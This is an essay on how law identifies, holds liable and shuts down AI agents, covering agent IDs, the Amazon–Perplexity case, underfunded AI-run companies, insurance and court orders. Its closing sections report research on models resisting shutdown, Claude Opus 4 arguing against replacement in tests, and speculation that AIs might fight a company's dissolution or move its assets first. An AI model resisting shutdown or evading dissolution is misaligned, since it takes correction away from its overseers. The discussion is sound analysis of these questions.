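| Mary reloads a saved session | Stay the same | Stays the same |
| Mary pastes an old session's text into a new one | Stay the same | New, and possibly not linked to the old one |
| Mary moves the agent's files to a new company, with new accounts and a new AI provider | All new | New, and probably not linked to the old one |

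Mary's accounts and key can stay the same while the agent changes completely, and the agent's ID can change while most of the agent stays the same. If two orders carry the same ID, the deployer treated them as part of one session, but whether one AI placed both depends on what counts as one AI. When Mary pastes the old text into a new session, Chalmers would say the same thread continues under two IDs. If her twelve instances share a goal, Arbel and colleagues would call them one agent with twelve IDs.

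*AICID* (2026) describes a prototype register for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. The register gives each system a permanent number and a public page, which should list at least the agent's name and type, its model and version, its human operator and the works it contributed to. A journal could use this to see that a contributor isn't human and to find the person running it. But none of these items proves that the named model did the work, so an operator could put a different model's paper under the same number.

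A supplier who wants payment may not care about any of this, as long as the record leads to Mary. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to trust an agent based on its history.

### One purchase from registration to revocation

Most tools that companies now use are meant to show that an agent has permission, and they identify the agent only incidentally. Blycha and colleagues list several. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps companies keep track of their agents. The OAuth 2.1 standard lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password.

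If Mary's drug supplier used OAuth to accept orders from customers' agents, a purchase could work like this:

1. The agent's developer registers its software with the supplier, which assigns the software an ID.
2. Mary logs in on the supplier's site and approves certain permissions, such as seeing prices and placing orders. The supplier then gives the software an access token that lasts an hour.
3. The software sends the token with an order for $80 of bandages. The supplier checks that the token is valid and covers orders, then charges Mary Inc.'s account.
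4. Mary later withdraws her permission. The supplier issues no more tokens, though the last one may work until its hour is up.

The supplier now has good evidence that somebody with Mary's login allowed the order. It knows which software product sent the order, but not which model chose the bandages. An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it, unless the supplier has tied it to a particular key.

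Newer payment schemes add evidence of what the customer agreed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If Mary is at her computer, she signs the final basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. In a dispute over 4,000 boxes of antibiotics, the supplier and the bank could check whether the order met her conditions. An A-corp's tokens would set similar limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, instead lets a shop confirm from a signature that Visa trusts the agent visiting its site.

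Blycha and colleagues object that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. For instance, Mary's receptionist might use the practice's login to approve the agent without asking her. The token would work, but Mary Inc. could still argue that the receptionist had no authority to approve the agent.

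The proposed remedy is the register of agents, together with legal terms that software can read and apply before each act. This could help if Mary had recorded that only she may approve an agent, because the software would then reject the receptionist's approval. If she hadn't, a court would have to decide under ordinary agency law, as it would for a human buyer.

### Finding the owner of a company

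A search for the person behind an AI agent may end at a company, and a Delaware company's certificate doesn't have to name its owners. A federal database was briefly meant to provide those names. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the US Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The database was not public, but law enforcement agencies could use it.

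In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, but could leave out American owners. Mary Inc. would therefore have nothing to report.

The exemption makes finding Mary slower, but investigators can still ask the company's bank, its registered agent or the tax authorities. If someone's AI agent operates through thirty companies, investigators could have to do this thirty times, perhaps with a different bank each time. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp would solve this problem for AI-run companies, because its owners would have to be on the public record.

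In Britain, anyone can search the company register for people who hold more than 25% of a company or otherwise control it. Since November 2025, the government has been phasing in identity checks for these people and for directors. But even a perfect ownership register would identify only a company's human owners. It wouldn't show which of the company's agents had acted, or whether a customer had been giving that agent instructions.

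### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity shows that identifying everyone involved doesn't settle who acted. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can tell the assistant to find a product. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

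Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping on a human's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026). On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges in its complaint that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025 (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

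Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, which required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called this a close question but granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the assistant from Amazon's store until the court decided the case.

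Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia.

On August 4 the court set the injunction aside. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the court held that it was the user who accessed the store, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. That law may define access more broadly, but the part Amazon invoked applies only to a person who causes unauthorized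 access, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on August 18, FindLaw reports. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, which has not yet held a trial.

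The ruling supports the view that courts can deal with AI agents without making them legal persons. The judges attributed the access to a human and didn't have to determine how many instances had run or whether the same one had shopped more than once. But they limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort.

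The result also depended on which computer contacted Amazon. If the assistant had logged in from Perplexity's own servers, the court might have found that Perplexity accessed the store, even with the same customer, model and instructions. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies that offer agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does too much could become the one who legally acts, but nobody yet knows where the limit is.

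Treating the user as the one who acts could harm users. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied more on those terms. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

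This dispute raises a problem for Chan and colleagues' proposal. They hoped that websites would encourage agents to carry IDs by giving better service to those that did. But an agent that identified itself to Amazon would be easier to block, and Amazon has business reasons to block some agents. It complains, for example, that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Developers may be reluctant to adopt IDs unless websites promise not to exclude an agent merely because a rival made it.

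### Privacy and anonymous speech

An ID that helps a victim find a fraudster can also help a company track its customers. A man might ask his AI agent to find a divorce lawyer and a small apartment. If the agent gives the same ID to the websites it uses for each search, their owners could compare records and work out that his marriage is ending. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies that track people across websites. They also warn that hackers could steal a deployer's list of which user is behind each ID, and that a government could demand it.

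Giving each session a new ID makes an agent harder to track, but also makes it harder to discover that one agent has cheated five suppliers. The links between related sessions that Chan and colleagues describe would help investigators, but they would also help anyone else with access to them track the agent.

Mandatory identification could also restrict speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. A law that required every AI agent to display its user's name might face a similar challenge from someone who used an agent to publish political opinions.

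Journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools, some of which work through accounts that users voluntarily share, as Perplexity's assistant does. In a brief in the Amazon case, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that hacking laws should not prohibit this. If every such tool had to carry an ID, a platform could use the ID to block the people investigating it.

Complete anonymity is hard to defend when one person's agent can run hundreds of false accounts. One compromise is to record who is responsible but keep the name sealed until a court orders its release. This is similar to the credential checks that Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps. Many American courts already require some evidence of wrongdoing before they order a website to identify an anonymous user. People would still have to trust whoever keeps the names.

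Ownership registers raise the same conflict. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to the names of companies' owners, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

Identification is easiest to justify for payments, because the bank already knows its customer, the harm can be large, and an ordinary purchase such as bandages expresses no opinion. It is harder to justify for an agent that only reads public web pages. Chan and colleagues would concentrate identification on large payments and on agents that contact humans, but an agent that phones voters about a ballot measure is also expressing its user's political views. A law could require the agent to tell voters that it is an AI without requiring it to name its user.

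## Who pays when a company run by AI causes harm

Finding the company behind an AI agent does a victim little good if the company has hardly any money. A defendant with too few assets to pay what a court awards is called judgment-proof. A judgment-proof company also has less reason to prevent harm.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the Harvard economist Shavell (1986) gave the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer can't lose more than $30,000, so it will treat the accident as if it cost only that much. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expressed the problem as a formula. If liability is strict, the injurer chooses the level of care that minimizes

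x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of care, H is the harm, A is the injurer's assets, and min(H, A) is the smaller of the two. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × H.

Suppose an AI runs a company with ten self-driving delivery vans. Each year there is a 5% chance that one of them will cause a crash that costs strangers $1 million. Thorough inspections would cost $20,000 a year and cut this chance to 1%. The company has $100,000 and no insurance, and its owner has limited liability.

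| Yearly cost | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | $0 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm to strangers | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total for society | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected payments by the company | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Total for the company | $5,000 | $21,000 |

Inspections cost $20,000 and prevent $40,000 of expected harm, so a company that could pay for any crash would buy them. This company couldn't, so it doesn't buy inspections, which would save it only $4,000.

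Because inspections lower the chance of a crash by 4 percentage points, they save the company 4% of whatever it stands to lose. That covers their cost only if the company has at least $500,000. (The figure is $495,000 if the company pays for inspections out of the same money, because a victim can't collect what it has already spent.)

A negligence rule would do slightly better. The company would owe nothing for a crash if it had inspected its vans, so inspections would save it 5% of its assets and be worth their cost once those assets reached $400,000. Shavell found the same advantage in the general case. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it knows which precautions were reasonable, and that may be hard to determine for a new kind of AI agent.

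A company with few assets may also run vans that are not worth their cost to society. Even with inspections, that cost is $30,000 a year, but the company will run the vans if they bring in more than $5,000 after other expenses.

These calculations assume that whoever runs the company weighs costs against benefits, which AI models do only some of the time. The problem also exists when humans are in charge. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it among companies that sell legal help from AI, many of which are young and have little money. Their terms of service also often limit what customers can claim, but such limits wouldn't apply to someone who never agreed to them, such as a pedestrian hit by a van.

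### Splitting one company into ten

Suppose the van company has $500,000, just enough to make inspections worthwhile, and its owner splits it into ten companies. Each has one van, $50,000 and a 0.5% chance of a crash each year. A $2,000 inspection would cut that chance to 0.1% and save the company $200 on average. Inspecting all ten vans would cost the owner $20,000 and save $2,000. A victim could now collect only $50,000 from the company whose van hit her, although the vans, the AI driving them and the owner's total investment are the same as before.

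According to Zucca's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, capital requirements for each company become ineffective when owners can create AI entities so cheaply. All ten van companies would comply with a law that required each to hold $50,000. Zucca adds that owners keep most of the protection even if each entity holds a few units of the business. For example, if the owner had five companies, each with two vans and $100,000, spending $20,000 on inspections would still save the owner only $4,000.

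Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding companies to discourage splitting. But splitting can save the company $22,500 a year. Before the split, its yearly costs from crashes and inspections were $25,000, whether or not it inspected its vans. After the split, the ten companies together pay $2,500 a year if they skip inspections. Splitting would be unprofitable only if each of the nine extra companies cost more than $2,500 a year, and an AI can keep ten sets of accounts nearly as easily as one.

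### What a victim can reach by piercing the veil

New York taxi owners used the same method with human drivers. John Walkovszky alleged that a cab had run him down and severely injured him. As Judge Fuld recounted in *Walkovsky v Carlton* (1966), the cab belonged to one of ten corporations in which William Carlton held stock. Each corporation had two cabs, apparently with only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance per cab. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, a law review note on the case, adds that the cabs were heavily mortgaged. Their operating licenses were valuable, but creditors could not take them.

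Walkovszky sued all ten corporations and also wanted Carlton to pay personally. New York's highest court ruled for Carlton by five votes to two. Fuld wrote that a court could not pierce the corporate veil just because a company had too little money and insurance to pay a victim. Otherwise, he reasoned, thousands of drivers who owned a single cab through a company would be personally liable. He thought the legislature should require more insurance if $10,000 was not enough.

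The other nine corporations were easier to hold liable. Walkovszky alleged that all ten shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Fuld wrote that if the ten were really one business, they would be liable to each other's creditors.

To hold Carlton himself liable, Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was really doing business personally, for instance by moving personal funds in and out of the corporations at will. Walkovszky amended his complaint, and in a second decision, *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Court of Appeals let the claim proceed, though he still had to prove it at trial.

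Judge Keating dissented in 1966, arguing that the organizers had deliberately underfunded the corporations and drained their income. He cited a California case about a girl who drowned in a public pool. The company running the pool had never had substantial assets, and the court treated this as a reason to impose personal liability on a man who had helped run it. An owner's liability may therefore depend on which state's law applies.

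Under the New York approach, someone injured by one of the ten vans could try to collect $500,000 from all ten companies, but would need further evidence to claim the other $500,000 from the owner. Arbel and colleagues list inadequate capital among the grounds for making an A-corp's owner pay, but it was not enough by itself in Carlton's case. They also want courts to tolerate less manipulation from A-corp owners, because AI systems are opaque and new companies are easy to create.

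AI could make these cases easier or harder to prove. If one agent schedules all ten vans and moves money between the companies to pay for repairs, that is good evidence of a single business. Merely using the same model isn't good evidence, because thousands of unrelated companies may use it too. Software can also keep each company's money separate, so the victim might not find the careless mixing of funds that Fuld was looking for.

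### Recovering money that the company has moved

A victim can sometimes recover money that a company has moved out of reach. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or an earlier version of it. This law lets a court undo a transfer that a debtor made to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. A court can also undo a transfer if the debtor was insolvent and received too little in return, whatever the debtor intended.

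Suppose one of the van companies has $50,000 when its van causes the $1 million crash, and its AI immediately gives $45,000 to a sister company. The victim can ask a court to reverse the gift without proving what the AI was trying to do. She can't recover money the company paid a supplier for electricity or computing power at a fair price, because the supplier gave equal value in return.

Profits that the owner withdrew before the crash are also hard to recover. Fuld noted that if Walkovszky won a judgment against the cab company, he could sue its stockholders for any dividends or property they had wrongfully received. But a dividend is not wrongful just because the company later has an accident. An owner can therefore withdraw the profits every month and leave the company with few assets without breaking this rule, as long as the company can pay its debts and has enough capital for its business.

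The law on voidable transfers also works better for money than for software. If the AI copies its memory files and customer list to a new company, the old company still has both, so it's unclear whether it has transferred anything. The victim could argue that the old company gave away the valuable right to use them. But she would first have to find the new company, and an AI can set up several companies and move money between them within minutes.

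### Why insurers can't easily pool a shared defect

Insurance lets many companies share losses that would ruin any one of them. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year, and one company's accident doesn't make another's more likely. An insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If it charges each company $20,000, it will collect $20 million, enough to cover the claims in more than 99.8% of years.

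Now suppose the danger comes from a hidden defect in the AI model that all 1,000 companies use, with a 1% chance each year that it causes every company to do $1 million of harm at once. The expected harm is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year it owes $1 billion and has $20 million from that year's premiums, or two cents for each dollar of harm. Signing up more companies would make the total more predictable if their accidents were independent, but with a shared defect, each new company adds another $1 million to what the insurer owes in that one year.

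Actual risks will usually lie between these two cases. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research in which Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even among companies with different AI providers. The Swiss Re Institute, quoted in Reinsurance News, similarly warns that reliance on a few large cloud and AI companies increases the risk of many losses at once. Data on past losses are also very limited, which makes these risks hard to price.

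Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses for US liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

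### The developer's share

A single van company can do little about a defect in the model it rents, but the developer can do much more. Zucca argues that the developer's incentives therefore matter most, although under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in its models.

Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. A lender that keeps none of the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators require it to keep at least 5%. Zucca likens the developer to the lender and the victims to the investors, except that the victims cannot price the risk.

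Suppose the 1,000 companies that share a model have $50,000 each. If the defect appears and causes $1 billion in harm, they can pay only $50 million, leaving $950 million unpaid. Spending $1 million on more testing would halve the yearly chance of a defect from 1% to 0.5%, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. If the developer had to pay 5% of the unpaid loss, it would owe $47.5 million after a disaster. The testing would then reduce its expected liability by only $237,500 a year, so it would refuse to pay for it.

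Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that its customers can't pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the whole harm. This makes sense because customers may pay more for a safer model, but only if they can see that it is safer. Zucca accepts that the 5% rule serves a different purpose, and uses it to show how far existing practice is from the necessary share.

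Capital rules can also fail to account for rare disasters. One standard in insurance regulation requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year. Suppose a regulator applied it to an AI developer that was liable for the whole $1 billion, and the yearly chance of the shared defect was 0.4%. If this were its only risk, the developer could meet the standard with no capital, because it would have no losses in 99.6% of years. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year but would not reduce the capital it had to hold. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

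### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several remedies applied to the ten van companies that have $50,000 each, assuming that the owner and the developer can pay $1 million if the law makes them liable. Inspections for all ten vans still cost $20,000 a year.

| Remedy | Most a victim of a $1 million crash can collect | What inspections save the owner's companies or the owner each year |
|---|---|---|
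| None | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Each company must hold $100,000 | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| All ten companies answer for each other's debts | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for $1 million, cheaper for inspected vans | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for $1 million, at one price for all vans | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The owner is personally liable | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Only the developer is liable | $1,000,000 | $0, unless the developer charges more for vans without inspections |

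Capital requirements are simple to state but must be high to work. Each one-van company would need $500,000 before inspections paid for themselves, so the ten together would need $5 million. That would exclude small owners whose vans do more good than harm. Shavell shows that, for this reason, the best requirement is lower than the full harm. Delaware's draft bill lets an official set the minimum for AICs.

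Insurance requires much less money in advance, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. The original company with $100,000 expects to lose $5,000 a year without insurance or inspections. Full insurance would cost it at least $10,000 on top of the $20,000 for inspections, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. A legislature would therefore have to make insurance compulsory.

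Shavell finds that compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. An insurer could check that a company's vans passed inspection or that its AI agent has a spending limit, but it would be harder to predict how the agent will behave in untested situations. The owner might also replace the model after the insurer sets the price, so the policy would need to require notice of such changes.

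*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) finds that insurers sometimes reduce harm, for example by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or paying for safety research. At other times they charge too little to win business, or encourage customers to meet formal requirements without becoming safer. For the largest AI developers, Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialized insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. The shared insurer would have too few customers to rely on pooling to pay for a disaster, so its main value would be making developers more careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

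Zucca's proposal to combine the liability of companies under common control reverses the effect of splitting. The ten van companies would again have $500,000 at stake, and nobody would need to buy insurance or set aside more money. But a court would have to discover that the same owner controlled all ten, and the victim would still lose $500,000. The rule also would not apply to ten companies with different owners, even if their AIs worked together.

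Making owners personally liable works only if they have money, so it is poorly suited to the student who poses as the controller of forty companies. Developers usually have more money than their customers, but perhaps not enough for a $1 billion disaster, so Zucca would require them to hold capital against it. Victims may be unable to find or sue the developer of a free model. Even when the developer is known, a court would have to decide whether a defect in the model, bad instructions or worn brakes caused the harm.

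Shavell suggests a combination of policies would be best, because each is imperfect. For the vans, the owner's companies could be jointly liable for poor maintenance, and the developer could be liable for defects in the driving software. Compulsory insurance could cover ordinary crashes, which are mostly independent, and the developer's capital could cover a defect that affects every van at once.

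### The case for keeping limited liability

Arbel and colleagues would let the owners of A-corps keep limited liability, at least at first. These owners would still lose whatever they had invested. Courts could also hold an owner responsible for ordering the harm, for carelessly building a dangerous system or for using the company to commit fraud. Limited liability would mainly protect an owner who could not practically have prevented what the AI did. Arbel and colleagues think making that owner pay would deter nothing and might be unfair.

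But as with Mary's ordering agent, liability could still affect whether someone uses an AI at all. Suppose no precaution could make the vans safer, and they cause $50,000 of expected harm a year and earn $10,000. An owner with limited liability and $100,000 in the company would run them, because the company would expect to pay victims only $5,000. An owner with unlimited liability and enough money to pay for any crash would keep them off the road.

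Arbel and colleagues also argue that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. Victims may be better off with a registered company that has $50,000 and a named owner than with an anonymous agent that has nothing. This is a good reason to offer some protection while registration is voluntary. Once the law requires registration, as Arbel and colleagues eventually want, owners won't need this incentive. They say the law could remove limited liability if experience shows that owners should bear more of the loss.

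Limited liability also helps new businesses raise money, because investors don't have to watch a company as closely when they can lose only what they put in. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that liability alone could make companies too cautious while a technology is new. But these benefits don't require limited liability for every kind of debt. A legislature could keep it for debts to lenders and suppliers and reduce it for debts to injured strangers, who can't check a company's finances in advance.

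Chesterman is more worried about whom limited liability would protect. In an ordinary company it protects shareholders, but in an AI entity it could protect engineers and developers who "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control." A legislature could avoid this by giving limited liability only to people who invest in an A-corp, not to the developer of its model.

### Duties that money can't replace

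Some legal duties require a company to do something or to stop doing something. Replacing the AI that runs the company doesn't end these duties, but it can affect whether the company is able to carry them out.

Suppose a museum pays an AI-run company to translate 40,000 old letters. After 20,000, the provider withdraws the model, and its replacement translates names and places differently. If the contract only promised accurate translations, the company is still responsible for delivering them, just as it would be if a human translator had quit. It could give the new model the earlier translations and a list of names, or hire someone else to finish the work. If the contract promised that a particular model would do all the work, the company may be unable to keep its promise.

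The museum would normally get money in either case. According to *Property Without Law* (2025), damages are the usual remedy for a broken contract, and the parties can't agree in advance that a court will order performance instead. If finishing the translations elsewhere costs $30,000 more, the company owes roughly that amount. But if the company has only $2,000, the museum gets neither the translations nor enough money to replace them.

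Judges sometimes order a company to keep a promise, such as a promise to sell a particular painting. They are reluctant to order a person to work for someone, partly because that is close to forced labor and partly because they can't easily supervise the quality of the work. The concern about forced labor doesn't apply to a company's software, unless AI systems have interests of their own. But the work would still be hard to supervise, and if the company has replaced the model, an order can't make the new one do what only the old one could.

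An injunction raises a different problem. Suppose a court forbids an AI-run company to use a customer list that its agent stole from a competitor, and a month later the owner installs a new model. If the new agent reads the old one's memory files, it may go on using the list. If it starts with an empty memory, it has neither the list nor any record of the injunction, and might buy the same list from a data broker. The injunction binds the company in both cases, and a court can usually find a company in civil contempt without proof that it disobeyed on purpose.

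A court usually threatens to fine a company for each day it disobeys an order. At $10,000 a day, a company with $50,000 would run out of money after five days, and the competitor's customers might have left by then. The company may also have no human manager to jail. The owner could go to jail for knowingly helping the company disobey, but not for failing to notice that a new agent had not been given the order.

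A court could deal with this by writing the order to account for changes to the company's AI. It could require the company to delete the list from every memory file, include the injunction in the instructions of every current and future agent, and withhold credentials from any agent whose instructions omit it. It could also order the owner by name to confirm each change of model in writing, so the owner would be personally in contempt for failing to do so.

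## Whether closing a company or an account stops the AI behind it

An injunction that binds a company through every change of model works only while the company exists. A court may also face the opposite problem, in which an AI agent keeps operating after its company is gone. In the earlier example of the investment firm, a court dissolved the firm because its agent had misled clients, and by that afternoon the same agent was advising clients through a new firm.

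Dissolving the firm was one of the orders the court could have made. The table compares seven, assuming that the agent runs on a Claude model hosted by Anthropic and that the firm keeps the agent's memory files on a rented cloud server.

| Order | Who can carry it out | What stops | What survives | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolve the company | A court or the state that registered it | New business in the firm's name | The agent and all its files | Staff, clients and suppliers |
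| Freeze its money | Banks, and companies that hold its cryptocurrency | Payments from those accounts | The agent, until its prepaid computing runs out | Anyone the firm owes |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them, or the services that accept them | Acts that need those credentials | The agent and its other credentials | People and agents that share the same key |
| Close its provider account | Anthropic | Every instance running under that account | The model, and memory files kept elsewhere | Other users of the account |
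| Cut off its computing | The cloud company, or whoever owns the machines | Whatever runs on those machines | Saved files and backups | Other customers, if they share the machines |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic | Every agent that uses the model | The weights and all customers' memory files | Every customer who uses the model |
| Delete the weights | Anyone who has a copy | The model, once the last copy is gone | Memory files, which another model could read | Every customer, permanently |

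The broadest orders do the most damage to people who did nothing wrong. If Anthropic withdrew the model to stop one dishonest adviser, a hospital that used the same model to summarize patient notes would lose it too. Freezing the firm's bank account would spare the hospital, but it wouldn't stop the agent immediately. If the firm spends $200 a day on computing and has paid $6,000 in advance, the agent can keep working for 30 days.

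Revoking a credential can cut off one user without affecting others. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Clara, an employee whose laptop is stolen. Her company's IT department revokes her access token, and nobody else has to change a password. A company can cut off one AI agent in the same way if each agent has its own token. However, the agent loses only what that token let it do, so an AI adviser that can no longer trade for its clients may still be able to tell them what to buy.

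Closing the provider account is often a good compromise, because it stops every instance the firm is running without affecting most of Anthropic's customers. It works less well if the account belongs to a software company that supplies agents to 300 firms, since the other 299 would lose theirs too. The firm's owner could also open a new account in a relative's name, load the memory files and continue.

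None of the seven orders directly removes those files, which are much of what distinguishes this agent from the others that run on the same model. A court could order the owner to hand the files over and swear that no copies remain. The owner could go to jail for lying, but the lie would be hard to detect because the files might fit on a memory stick.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

Anthropic can close an account within minutes, and its customers never receive the model weights. A court that wants to stop an agent running on Anthropic's servers can therefore address its order to Anthropic, which should be able to identify the agent's account from its records.

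The court would have a harder time stopping the AI if the firm had downloaded an open model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and was running it on a computer in its office. There would be no provider account to close. Alibaba could stop offering the model for download or delete its own copy, but neither would remove the copies people already had. The police would have to find and seize the computer, and even then the owner could restore a backup on another one.

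Seizing that computer would at least affect only the firm. An order against a hosted model is easier to carry out, but if it goes beyond a single account, it also affects users who have no connection to the firm.

Many agents fall between these two cases because they run open models on rented cloud servers. The cloud company can shut down the server without help from the model's developer. But the agent's owner can rent another server, perhaps in a country whose courts don't enforce the order.

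### The company as the unit of survival

Arbel and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as surviving for as long as its company, or "A-corp", does. If Anthropic ended one Claude instance but the A-corp continued, this would not count as a shutdown, because the A-corp would still have its property, reputation and contracts. Dissolving the A-corp would be "genuine shutdown", even if someone still had the model's weights.

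Arbel and colleagues propose this for a reason that comes from AI safety research. Developers want to know whether a system will resist being turned off, but they can't test this properly without deciding what counts as being turned off. The paper cites evidence that some models' resistance to shutdown varied with what researchers told them about other copies. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a company still exists.

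They also expect the AIs in an A-corp to start caring about its survival, because it holds the resources they need. Developers could encourage this by training whole A-corps and rewarding the company's results rather than a single model's.

This definition gives strange results when a company replaces its agent or an agent moves to a new company. The haulage company's owner replaced the agent that had overloaded the trucks, but by this definition the agent survived because the company did. The definition also counts the investment firm's agent as shut down, although it had new clients at a new firm by the afternoon. The definition might seem sensible to a supplier with an unpaid bill, who cares about the company's property and contracts, but it would do little to reassure the new firm's clients.

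Arbel and colleagues would answer that an agent without a company can't do much. They compare weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube. A copy needs computing power to do anything, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer dealing with a registered A-corp, which can be sued if it doesn't pay.

But a seller who is paid in advance has little need for a buyer it can sue, so this answer, like their theory of thick identity, depends on compulsory registration.

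Arbel and colleagues concede that the definition is incomplete. An instance might care about its own existence as well as the company's, and so might resist being switched off even if the company continued. If the AIs did learn to care about their company, they might accept the loss of any one instance but fight the company's dissolution, which is one of the strongest powers a state has over a company. They could do this lawfully, by having the company hire a lawyer, or they could move its assets before the court ruled.

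### What Anthropic's promise to keep old models preserves

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public and every model it used significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists.

One of Anthropic's reasons for preserving old models was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it sometimes misbehaved. A model that might run again could have less reason to resist being shut down. Anthropic also wanted to let researchers study old models, to help users who were attached to them, and to allow for the possibility that models have welfare.

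Anthropic's promise covers the weights but doesn't keep the model running. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so the company still withdraws old ones. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it and records any preferences it has about future models, but the company did not promise to act on them.

The weights also contain nothing about a particular customer's agent. If the investment firm deleted its agent's instructions and memory files, Anthropic could later restore the model but not the agent's history. If the firm kept the files, the agent might be able to resume its work years later.

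Arbel and colleagues point out that a promise to keep an AI's weights will reassure it only if the goals belong to the weights. The promise might do little to reassure the models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with a running instance, for example. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* says the promise is a welcome precedent, but that the case for its direct benefits is weaker than it first appears.

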